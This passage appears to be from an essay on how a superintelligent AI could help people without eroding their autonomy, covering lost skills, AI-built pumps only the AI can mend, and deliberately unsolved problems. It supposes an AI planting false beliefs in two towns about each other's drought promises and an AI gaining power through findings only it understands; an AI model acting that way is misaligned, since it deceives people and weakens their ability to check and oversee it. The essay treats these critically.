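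Even if each resident's decision to leave the pump to the AI is sensible, the region may end up with nobody who can tell whether it is working properly. A council could deal with this by paying a few people to keep the skill, much as countries pay soldiers in peacetime. The residents would then have decided through their own institutions to keep the skill, and only those who took the job would have to learn it.

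This works only if the AI leaves people's choices alone. Heitzig and Potham point out that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other if this made everyone better able to attain their goals. For example, it might tell each town that the other has promised to save water during a drought. Both towns might end up with more water, but neither council would have based its decision on the truth. Ellerman's advice would rule out this kind of deception, but the formula for total power would not.

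### Tools that only the AI can mend

A superintelligence might offer the poorer town a pump that no human could understand. Like the consultant's payroll spreadsheet, the pump would work without the giver's help until something went wrong. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar problem with knowledge. An AI that shares its research findings could gain more power than the people it informs, because only the AI can understand some of the findings.

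People already depend on telephones they couldn't build. But teams of people somewhere can build them, and a customer who dislikes one company's telephones can buy another's. If no group of people could repair the new pump, nobody could compete with the AI or check its work.

The AI could also design a less capable pump that local mechanics can maintain. Suppose it uses a fifth more electricity. The town might well accept the extra electricity use for an irrigation ditch but prefer the better machine for a hospital, especially if it kept the old one in working order as a backup. The AI would have to explain the difference, and the residents would have to believe it, so even this choice depends on their ability to check what the AI tells them.

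Enhancement could remove the problem by helping people understand the better pump. Until then, a tool from a superintelligence is autonomy-oriented help only if people can repair it, replace it or manage without it.

### Problems left unsolved on purpose

If a superintelligence could solve a problem instantly but leaves it to people, the difficulty is in a sense artificial. They may feel like a child whose father has let her win at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would do if technology had solved all their practical problems. He argues that this would remove the need for much more than paid work. If people could become fit or learn a language without effort, they would have no practical reason to exercise or study.

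One of his replies is that people can adopt goals that include their own effort, as they do in games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in would not help her. Millions of people still play chess, although programs have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s. The difficulty in such games is real, even though the players chose it. The child's victory is hollow because her father deceived her, and an AI could avoid such deception by telling people that it knows the answer and will give it whenever they ask.

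Yudkowsky's related essay *Free to Optimize* emphasizes control. He describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, even imperfectly. Someone can do this without making her own baskets. A resident who decides where the water goes is steering even if the AI built the pump, whereas mending a pump in a museum workshop is a hobby. Steering requires outcomes that depend on her, so an AI that quietly corrected all her mistakes would take that control away, even if it left her plenty of puzzles to solve.

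Games can't replace every kind of capacity. Chess skill matters only to people who enjoy chess, but the ability to check the AI is useful for as long as the AI could be wrong or its owners could misuse it. Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator, and the staged exercise is useful because real engines can fail. Before people stopped practising how to check the AI because they thought it never failed, they would need good evidence of that, and the AI's own assurance wouldn't be enough.
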